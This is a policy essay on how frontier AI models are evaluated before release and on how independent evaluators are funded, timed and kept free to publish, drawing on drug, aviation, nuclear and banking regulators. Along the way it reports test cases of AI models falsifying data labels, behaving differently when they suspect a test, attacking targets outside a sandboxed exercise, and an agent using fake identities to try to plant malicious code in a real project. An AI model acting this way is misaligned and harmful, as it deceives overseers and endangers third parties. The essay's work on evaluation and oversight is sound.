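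Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that in windows of up to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that fail. Like limited access, a short window weakens a finding that a model is safe more than a finding that it is dangerous.

### Thirty thousand runs in three days

Compute is the easiest part of an evaluation to speed up. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, with high-speed access for two of them. In one test, Apollo checked whether the model falsified data labels while working on a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs (0.17%) and in none of another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

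By the rule of three, no cases in 20,000 runs means that the true rate under those conditions is probably below about 1 in 6,700. Yet Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intended, because the testing window was short and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

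A model may behave better in a test than in deployment if it detects signs that it is being tested. Repeating the same test cannot show whether this is happening, because the model can recognise the test every time. Apollo would have needed to design more realistic tests, check that the model did not recognise them as tests, and then run them.

AISI had a similar problem with Astra. In simulated hacking exercises, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI did not know how much this affected the model's actions. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when it gave OpenAI its findings for the system card.

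### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Seven months before the Astra test, Apollo decided not to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent it one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than those dates suggest. Anthropic wrote in its system card that Apollo declined at that stage because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop.

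This was a reasonable choice. A statement that Apollo had "found no serious problems" would have been easy to quote and hard to interpret. With Astra, Apollo published its numbers with a warning. This gives other researchers more to work with, but people can repeat the numbers without the warning.

Anthropic was free to release Claude Opus 4.6 without the assessment, and did so. A body with binding authority would need a rule for cases where the evaluator has reached no conclusion. Letting the developer go ahead would give it a reason to allow the evaluator too little time, but making the developer wait would let the evaluator block a decision by never finishing. A fair compromise would let the evaluator declare that it had too little time, which would extend the window once, by a fixed number of days.

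More careful work on Claude Opus 4.6 came after its release. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and then a revised version that it received on 3 March. METR published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the release. A review at that point is too late to inform the release decision, though it can improve the next one.

### Testing a model that is still changing

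Developers often change a model during the testing window. They may train it further, change which requests it refuses, or add filters. An evaluator that starts early gets more time but may test a different model from the one the public receives. Waiting for the final checkpoint, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, avoids this problem but leaves less time for testing.

AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 show why late changes matter. OpenAI announced that it had fixed a problem with the model's cyber safeguards. It said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity attacks on those safeguards. AISI could not properly test that version before launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

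Changes to refusals can also distort capability scores. SecureBio found that two earlier models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests. If a developer makes a model refuse more often in the last week of training, the model's score may fall even though it is just as capable as before. Testing a helpful-only version reduces this problem.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests doing most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one the developer will release. AISI notes that nobody has settled how similar the proxy needs to be.

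One practical check is to run the same short set of tests on both versions. Suppose the early checkpoint succeeds in 30% of runs, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of runs needed on each version is about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With rates of 0.3 and 0.4, the answer is about 353 attempts, or about five at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's cyber suite. An evaluator could run these in a day or two but might still miss a smaller change.

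The check does not work for rare behaviour, because detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 runs on each version. An evaluator can therefore carry over an early finding about hacking ability if a short retest gives similar results, but not a finding that the model almost never deletes its logs. To rely on the second finding, the evaluator would need to repeat the search on the final version or know exactly what the developer changed.

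### The argument over delay

Developers have reasons to keep windows short. A long test takes up their staff's time, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, and may delay a release. Developers also release new models in quick succession. METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later. A window of 20 working days takes four weeks, or 40% of that interval. If only one company agreed to wait, its competitors could release first.

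A rule that covered every frontier developer in a country would remove most of that disadvantage, though it would not bind companies elsewhere. The companies' leaders have also become more open to delay. In September 2026, several of them called for slower development of frontier AI, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The US government already asks for certain models up to 30 days before outside partners get them. Thirty days include at least 20 weekdays, so an independent evaluator testing a model during the same period would add no further delay.

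Another objection is that freezing a model for four weeks would hold back improvements, including safety fixes. This is a good argument against restarting the 20 days after every change. The evaluator could run its long tests on an early checkpoint and keep the last few days for comparing versions and testing new safeguards. The law could let developers make urgent safety fixes at any time, provided they told the evaluator exactly what had changed.

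Security is the developers' strongest argument, because testing a powerful model can cause harm. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes cyber tests in which researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and used fake identities it had created to persuade a maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

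Evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR's *Updates* records two incidents earlier in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, they systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

These incidents support isolating tests more than shortening them. Unauthorised actions occurred in 8% of the runs that eWeek describes. At that rate, a 50-run test, which an evaluator could finish in a day, would produce about four such runs. A 20-day isolated test would probably be safer than a three-day test connected to the outside world. A longer window does give thieves more time to steal an evaluator's access, but accounts that expire automatically limit that risk.

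The case against delay is weaker for autonomy approvals than for releases. If a company wants to let a coding agent merge its changes without human review, it can keep using the agent and reviewing its changes while the evaluator works. A 20-day test would take some engineers' time and slow the agent down, but it would not delay a product launch.

### Testing that does not wait for a release

Even 20 days of testing before release can come too late, because developers use models internally first. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Mowshowitz (2026) works out from the company's dates that OpenAI put the model to work on a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, on 1 September and finished on 5 September. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once. If an evaluator had started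 a 20-day test on the day training began, it would have had about 12 days left when the agents finished.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have access that continues from one model to the next. They could then build their tests while a model is still in training and use the last days before a decision to check what has changed.

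Apollo Research has started to try this at OpenAI, where six of its staff will work inside the company for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can bring this out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. The pilot provides about six times as many person-days as the 20-day schedule for four people, though its scope is much broader.

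Apollo would benefit from this approach because it would get much of the work, but its argument about timing is sound. It also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

Periodic assessment of whole companies, as in METR's pilot, needs fewer people than a permanent team at each developer. It suits the parts of a company that matter most for autonomy approvals, such as monitoring software and rules for agents, because these parts usually outlast any one model. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to an October 2026 METR report.

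The drawback is that developers can release new models between assessments. METR's pilot ended in March 2026 and its next exercise began in August. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between.

Extra tests after important changes can fill some of that gap. UK AISI suggests testing when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when a developer gives a model new tools or a longer memory, and when outside research reveals new ways to use it. An autonomy approval should also be on that list. A company could then have to give 20 working days' notice before removing a human check, even if the agent had been in use for months and no new model was due.

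## Publishing findings free of company and political control

An evaluator that has enough time to reach a sound conclusion may still not be free to publish it. METR has twice tested OpenAI models under contracts that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's report. In June 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

Publication lets outsiders check whether an evaluator does good work. METR published all of its conflicting time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, so other researchers could see how unreliable the measurement was. If METR had sent only a single figure to one official, they would probably never have noticed the problem.

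An evaluator that cannot publish also loses much of its influence. Neither CAISI nor METR can order a developer to do anything. Their influence comes from customers, journalists, legislators and other companies' safety teams reading their findings. A private report reaches a few officials, who can ignore it without explaining why. Congress also has few recent reports showing what CAISI does with its money, even as it decides how much to give the agency.

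### How the US centre stopped publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had directed the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented that month's executive order on frontier AI. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

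Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's public tests of DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The centre had published the latest of those tests on 1 May, less than six weeks before the Journal's story. Budd also praised the National Security Agency's (NSA) expertise and wanted it to work alongside the centre.

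In August, Congressman Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained in a letter to the Commerce Department that the centre was no longer publishing some of its results on Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The missing results concerned content manipulation, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), and Khanna wanted answers by 1 September. He linked the missing results to the centre's lack of a permanent director. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the centre still had a director when the Journal reported the halt.

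The centre had not resumed regular publication by November, but some findings still came out. A July evaluation by the centre and AISI, quoted in Khanna's letter, found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST also announced the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2.

White House officials may have been helping to run the centre before the halt. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage it six months earlier, and that the administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

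The Associated Press reported, in a story ABC News carried on 8 November, that the White House connection had spread to the centre's officials more generally, who had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who would not give their names. Congress would have difficulty examining an informal arrangement, because there may be no document setting out who can change a report or stop its release.

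### Two readings of the White House's role

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the centre's findings might be altered or muted to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's cuts to agencies and its susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

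Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. This is plausible, because officials deciding whether to delay a model can easily overlook a small unit inside NIST and are more likely to include White House staff in the discussion.

Both readings could prove right, since the centre could become better funded and more influential inside government while telling the public less. So far there is more evidence that it will tell the public less than that it will gain money or influence. The administration has asked Congress for more money for the centre, but it drew up that request months before the planned move. The halt shows that officials are willing to suppress the centre's reports, though there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

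The concentration of control is a problem even if everyone involved acts in good faith. Cairncross helped to halt publication and is due to supervise some of the centre's senior staff. His office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold new models back from AISI. The centre's supervisors have restricted both the publication that would expose a mistake by the centre and, for a time, the foreign tests that might have contradicted it.

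### The unpublished federal framework

The administration has also kept its rules for testing models secret. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that it had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities by 3 August. A White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

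The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the framework. Its sources expected the framework to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property for the government's early access to models. The June executive order classifies the process for measuring cyber abilities, but it neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework.

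Several groups requested the framework. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), Senate Democrats asked the administration to explain its standards within 30 days. They argued that clear rules would help national security by preserving companies' incentives to build and use trusted American models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter to the president on 9 September, a day before CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished.

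The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, seeking the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that redactions covered almost everything of interest, although the pages showed that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer took part in the discussions.

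The two sides reached an agreement later that month. But in early November, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was then three months old and still secret.

### What a company can keep out of a report

Companies control publication mainly through their contracts with evaluators. The terms differ a great deal in how much they let a company hide.

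| Contract term | What the developer can do | What readers may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Forbid the evaluator to reveal particular facts | Some of the evidence |
| Review before release | Read a draft and ask for changes | Little, if the evaluator can refuse |
| Redaction | Remove its own non-public information | Evidence, but usually not the conclusion |
| Approval | Block a conclusion or the whole report | Everything, perhaps even the fact that a test took place |

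METR's November 2025 contract for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max required confidentiality and gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's draft. Approval had to come from OpenAI's communications team as well as its lawyers. Lawyers have an obvious reason to check a draft for trade secrets, but the communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation. OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding about the limits of the review, which OpenAI could have abandoned without breaking the contract.

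Giving developers the right to approve reports before publication can mislead readers even when every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators write one report on each of 100 tests, and 20 of the reports describe a serious problem. If developers block 10 of those 20 and approve the rest, the public sees 90 reports, 10 of which describe a serious problem. The apparent rate is 11%, when the true rate is 20%. Readers could allow for this if they knew that ten reports were missing, but a confidentiality agreement can prevent evaluators from disclosing the tests as well as the results.

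METR got better terms for its early 2026 report on four companies, but OpenAI again had a right of approval when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June. An evaluator that negotiates each contract separately can lose the better terms it won in an earlier one.

Developers have another kind of control when they publish an evaluator's findings themselves, as OpenAI did with AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra. Even in a fair summary, the developer can choose which result comes first. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing their own version on the same day.

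A reasonable contract would give the developer a fixed number of days to identify secrets, leave the conclusions to the evaluator, and require the report to mark each redaction. A legislator who wants to know how free an evaluator is should ask for the contract, because a promise of "editorial independence" on a website may not match it.

### What should stay secret

Some results are dangerous to publish. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the developer fixes the weakness. Details of how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous for much longer. Evaluators also need to protect their test questions, since a developer could train a model on published ones, by accident or on purpose, and make the next score meaningless. If a threshold for hacking ability is public, a developer might tune a model to score just below it.

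Autonomy approvals would create more findings that need to be kept secret. For example, an evaluator might find that a company's monitoring software does not cover one group of servers. Publishing that finding would help thieves, and a future AI model might learn about the gap from its training data.

But these are reasons to withhold details, and the US halt went much further. AISI publishes success rates on cyber tasks while keeping many of the tasks private. The finding that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks alerts its users to a risk without showing anyone how to carry out an attack. The centre's findings on content manipulation seem even less useful to a hacker.

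Publishing even the conclusion of an evaluation can do some harm, because attackers can learn from it which model to use. This matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. But serious attackers can test such a model themselves, while a small business or a hospital probably cannot and depends on published warnings. For most models, an evaluator could publish its conclusion at once and hold back the details until the developer has fixed the problem. Security researchers do something similar with software flaws, often giving the maker 90 days before they publish.

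### Safeguards and their limits

A legal duty to publish would be the most direct protection. The law could require the evaluator to report within, say, 60 days of a model's release or an autonomy approval. Each report would state the version tested, the dates, the level of access, the main conclusion, and how many passages the evaluator withheld and why.

The Protect Democracy case shows how a government can get round a duty to publish. The Freedom of Information Act already gives the public a right to many federal records, and the government answered with 132 pages of redactions. A judge or an inspector general would need the power to read the withheld passages and order their release. An evaluator might also avoid the duty by not running tests that could embarrass its minister. Listing every test in a public register before it begins would make missing tests and missing reports easier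 to spot.

Classified annexes let an evaluator publish its conclusion and send sensitive evidence to people with security clearance. The Senate Democrats suggested this format for the administration's reply to them. But the government decides what belongs in the annex, and few legislators have staff who could tell whether a cyber evaluation was competent.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's classified assessments of AI models, which would provide expert scrutiny without publication. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. However, the Defense Department would choose the centres, and it includes the NSA, whose judgements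 they would be checking. The centres would probably be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

Fixed terms could protect a director who publishes an unwelcome report, but only if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but President Trump fired James Comey in 2017, less than four years into Comey's term. The US Constitution restricts Congress's power to limit dismissals. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a law that prevented the president from dismissing the head of a consumer finance regulator without good cause. The Court left more room to protect lower-ranking officials who have limited duties and make no policy. Congress might therefore be able to protect a director who only tests models and reports the results, but would have more difficulty protecting one who could veto a company's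 plans. A fixed term for the director would also not protect the staff, including any whom the White House wanted to move.

Multi-year funding would make it harder to punish an evaluator by cutting its next budget. Congress would have to appropriate the money, not just authorise it as in H.R. 9363, and could still cancel it later. Secure funding also does not help an evaluator that is under orders not to publish. CAISSI's $10 million for the year stayed the same when it stopped publishing.

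A determined government could get round all of these safeguards, which is a good reason to have more than one body test each model. AISI sits inside a government department, so British ministers could probably silence it too, but they are unlikely to do so at the same time and for the same reasons as the White House. Before joint tests, CAISI and AISI could agree that each may publish its own findings even if the other cannot.

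## How other regulators license firms richer than themselves

Few regulators are as rich as the companies they license. Pfizer spent about $10.8 billion on research and development in 2024, around six times what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends a year reviewing all companies' new drugs. JPMorgan Chase's 2023 profit of $49.6 billion was about 40 times the budget of the agency that supervises its main bank. Yet the FDA can keep a Pfizer drug off the market, and JPMorgan's supervisor can order the bank to change how it manages risk.

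| Regulator | Staff | Annual cost | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, drug review | 5,153 staff-years (fiscal 2025) | $1.76 billion | Company fees (77%) |
| Federal Aviation Administration, office overseeing Boeing | 47 (2021 report) | – | Taxes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 (2024) | About $944 million | Company fees (more than 80%) |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, national banks | About 3,500 (2023) | About $1.2 billion | Company fees (nearly all) |

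The three agencies whose costs appear in the table each spend roughly $340,000 a year per staff member, including rent and contracts. IFP's "equipped" version of the US AI centre would cost about $454,000 per post on the same basis, which looks generous, although AI specialists earn more than most inspectors. The bigger gap is in staff numbers, as CAISI has perhaps 20 to 35 posts for the whole frontier AI industry, fewer than the Federal Aviation Administration had for Boeing alone.

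### Making the applicant pay for the evidence

Drug companies design and pay for the trials that show whether their drugs work, usually after discussing the design with the FDA, and then submit the results. FDA reviewers check the data and decide whether the company may sell the drug. The agency therefore needs enough experts to find flaws in the evidence, but it doesn't need the money to run the trials itself.

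Companies also pay for most of the review. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists a fiscal 2027 fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data, plus $416,857 a year for each approved product. The FDA pools the fees, so no reviewer's salary depends on a particular company. The agency may spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on drug review, about $288 million in 2025, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

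This pays for far more scrutiny than any AI model gets. In fiscal 2025 the FDA received the equivalent of about 119 full applications and had about 43 staff-years for each. Much of that time goes to other work, such as overseeing trials and reviewing changes to existing drugs, but even a tenth of it would be more than four staff-years per application. Four evaluators testing a model for 20 days provide about a third of a staff-year.

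Fee income does not guarantee that a regulator can hire staff. By the end of fiscal 2025, the FDA's main drug centre had filled only one of four reviewer posts created to handle a growing workload. Unspent fees rose from $297 million to $414 million over the year. Some of that money was legally unavailable or set aside for refunds, and the reserve was within its legal limits. Total staff-years also grew by 3%. But an AI evaluator with a similar income could also have money for staff and be unable to find people to hire.

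Fees also give companies a say in how the agency works. American Action Forum's *Primer* describes the fee programmes as negotiated five-year agreements that tie industry's money to performance goals, including review deadlines. The current agreement expires in September 2027. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but a reviewer who is short of time may still settle for weaker evidence.

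A frontier AI regulator could copy the fees and the burden of proof. If six developers split the $84 million annual cost of IFP's equipped centre equally, each would pay $14 million a year, about nine hours of OpenAI's research and development spending in early 2025. But the FDA collects annual fees on 2,781 products, while an AI regulator would have only a few large payers. The law would have to make the fee compulsory, because otherwise one company could threaten to withhold a sixth of the regulator's income.

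The FDA's test methods are harder to copy. Before a drug trial starts, the company and the agency can agree on how many patients it needs and what result would count as success. AI models, unlike drugs, often suspect that they are being tested. Developers also keep changing them, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after approval unless the company applies to change it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

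Frontier AI also lacks the legal rule that makes drug companies cooperate with the FDA. A company cannot sell a new drug until the agency approves it. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA approved 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones in the first round of review, according to its preliminary figures. The other applicants had to do more work, wait or give up. An AI developer whose evaluator reaches no conclusion can still release the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.

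### Letting the manufacturer check for the regulator

A new aircraft design also needs approval, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers do much of the checking. It authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to confirm, on the FAA's behalf, that a design meets federal rules. The company pays these employees, who know the aircraft better than an outsider could. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX.

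Delegation seemed to work between 2010 and 2018, when US airlines had one passenger death. The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical designs for its own engineers. On the 737 MAX, however, it went from delegating 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before certifying the aircraft.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings from that sensor set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

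Boeing's delegates had several chances to alert the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact", and a delegate agreed. In 2016 a delegate raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not tell the FAA. Four delegates knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, which the pilot considered catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

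Some of this silence broke no rule, because delegates had no general duty to pass on safety concerns. They also had reason to keep quiet. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the delegates who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The problem extended beyond Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from a man who had to test General Electric engines for the FAA while preparing them to pass the same tests.

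The FAA could not make up for what its delegates left out. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that the FAA had also not fully understood Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after that crash. World of Aviation reported that the watchdog also criticised the limited resources of the FAA's Boeing office, which had 47 employees.

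FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers, so hiring more would not have been enough. The House committee describes two cases in which managers sided with Boeing against the agency's experts, over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. The FAA's penalties were also small. Boeing initially paid $12 million under a 2015 settlement over repeated safety and quality failures, about five hours of its 2018 gross profit.

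The watchdog separately concluded that the system did not ensure the delegates were independent enough, so that criticism does not rest only on the House report, which the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote and some readers might consider partisan. The watchdog also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which means the process itself was at fault. Two of its 14 recommendations to the FAA are still listed as open.

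A law that let AI developers run official tests on their own models would also delegate regulatory work, and for the same reason, since the developers have most of the experts and nearly all the compute. The FAA's delegation failed on a new system even though the agency had its own engineers and decades of written standards. Almost every frontier AI system is new, so a regulator would have little routine work it could safely hand over.

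The rules that Boeing's delegates lacked would be easier to apply to AI developers. A law could require a developer's testers to report safety concerns directly to the regulator, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. The regulator, not the developer, should also decide which changes are important. Boeing avoided scrutiny by presenting MCAS as an addition to an old system, and an AI developer could likewise present the removal of human review as a small change to its workflow.

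### Putting inspectors inside the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and, according to Charnock and colleagues, stations at least two of its own inspectors at each plant. Federal rules give these resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees, subject to security and safety checks. They walk the site, watch maintenance and read the operator's records of faults. AI evaluators embedded at developers would have a similar role.

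The US has about 54 nuclear plants, so the minimum is 108 residents, only roughly 4% of NRC staff. When a resident finds a problem they cannot assess alone, specialists elsewhere in the agency can analyse it. An AI evaluator that placed most of its staff inside companies would lose that support.

Reactor operators fund most of the work of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all its budget from fees, except for some activities that taxpayers fund. Operators pay more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus hourly charges for inspections and licensing work. An operator cannot avoid an inspection by refusing to pay, because it needs its licence to run the plant.

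Even inspectors stationed permanently at a plant can miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant. The damage had been growing for years while NRC inspectors worked at the site.

The agency had also passed up a chance to find the hole sooner. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The NRC instead let the owner, FirstEnergy, keep running it until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the company's losses had strongly influenced this decision, but the NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion. The NRC was probably not protecting its own fee income, since an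 owner still owes a reactor's annual fee during a temporary shutdown. Davis-Besse suggests that a regulator with a legal veto may hesitate to use it when a shutdown is expensive and the danger is uncertain.

AI law could copy the NRC's right of entry and its compulsory fees, but physical access would be less useful to an AI regulator. A reactor stays in one place for decades, so an inspector can learn its equipment and notice a new leak. A developer's agents may run in several data centres at once, and an inspector standing beside the machines would learn almost nothing about what the agents were doing. Inspectors would need to read the agents' logs instead, which takes computing power. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Charnock and colleagues put the cost of the AI-assisted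 analysis at roughly $400,000, or 4% of CAISSI's annual budget from Congress.

Nuclear regulators also have more people to recruit from than AI evaluators do. The NRC can hire people who have run reactors for the US Navy, worked at national laboratories or studied nuclear engineering. Very few people have run a frontier developer's internal agents, and nearly all of those people work for the developers.

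### Supervising banks all year round

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. Its examiners review a bank's loans, risk models and management, give the bank a confidential rating and order it to fix weaknesses. The OCC keeps staff on site continuously at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, according to Charnock and colleagues. It examines smaller banks periodically.

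Banks pay for the OCC through fees based mainly on their size. The agency can also set salaries above the ordinary federal pay scale for all its staff, not just a few senior people. Congress extended this power to the main bank regulators in 1989, during the savings and loan crisis. OCC salaries don't match Wall Street's, but they let the agency offer experienced examiners a career in government. Senior examiners who leave must usually wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

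Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its supervisor, the Federal Reserve, had money, set its own pay and monitored the bank constantly. The bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. In its own review, the Federal Reserve found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

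Its depositors could not have known about the 31 findings, because bank examination results are confidential. Secrecy can prevent a panic, but it also removes public pressure on the bank to fix its problems and on the supervisor to act.

Signature Bank in New York failed two days later. Its federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), can also pay above the ordinary scale. Yet the FDIC reported that since 2020 about 40% of its posts for examining large banks in the New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. Higher pay helps, but it may not be enough in a city where the regulated firms pay much more. AI evaluators face the same difficulty in London and San Francisco.

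The pay rules would be the easiest feature of bank supervision to copy, since Congress could extend them to CAISI without waiting for the science of AI evaluation to improve. Bank examiners also have common measures, such as the amount of capital a bank holds against losses, and a large supply of accountants and former bankers to hire from. AI evaluators have no equivalent of a capital ratio, and they would have to keep up with companies that change faster than Silicon Valley Bank did.

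Bank licensing offers a useful model for decisions too frequent to approve one by one. A bank needs a charter before opening, but it does not need permission for each loan. It works within limits that the supervisor can tighten. A regulator could similarly let an AI developer remove minor human checks within set limits, and require approval only when an agent gained access to something important, such as the systems that train or monitor other models.

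### What a law can create

The four systems do not all meet the same conditions, but each has more to work with than frontier AI does.

| Condition | Drugs | Aircraft | Reactors | Banks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed test methods | Clinical trials | Airworthiness standards | Engineering standards | Accounting and capital rules | At an early stage |
| Slow product cycle | Years | Years | Decades | Mixed; a run can take hours | Often weeks or months |
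| Physical site to inspect | Factories and trial sites | Factories and test aircraft | The plant | Offices, but mainly records | Mainly software and logs |
| Experts outside the firms | Universities and hospitals | Airlines and armed forces | Navy and national laboratories | Accountants and former bankers | Few |
| "Not until approved" | Each new drug | Each new design | Each plant | Each bank, but not each loan | No general rule |

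A legislature could create the last condition with a single vote. It could also slow the product cycle a little by requiring developers to give notice before they remove a human check. Requiring them to keep complete logs could make up for the lack of a physical site. But reliable tests and experienced inspectors take years to develop, even with generous funding.

It matters that an AI regulator has accepted tests and enough experts before it gains the power to block a system. When the FDA rejects a drug, it can point to a trial whose design the company usually discussed with it in advance. An AI regulator that blocked a system based on a disputed test would have a much weaker case in court. If it gained that power before it had enough experts, it would probably have to rely on the developers' staff, as the FAA relied on Boeing's.

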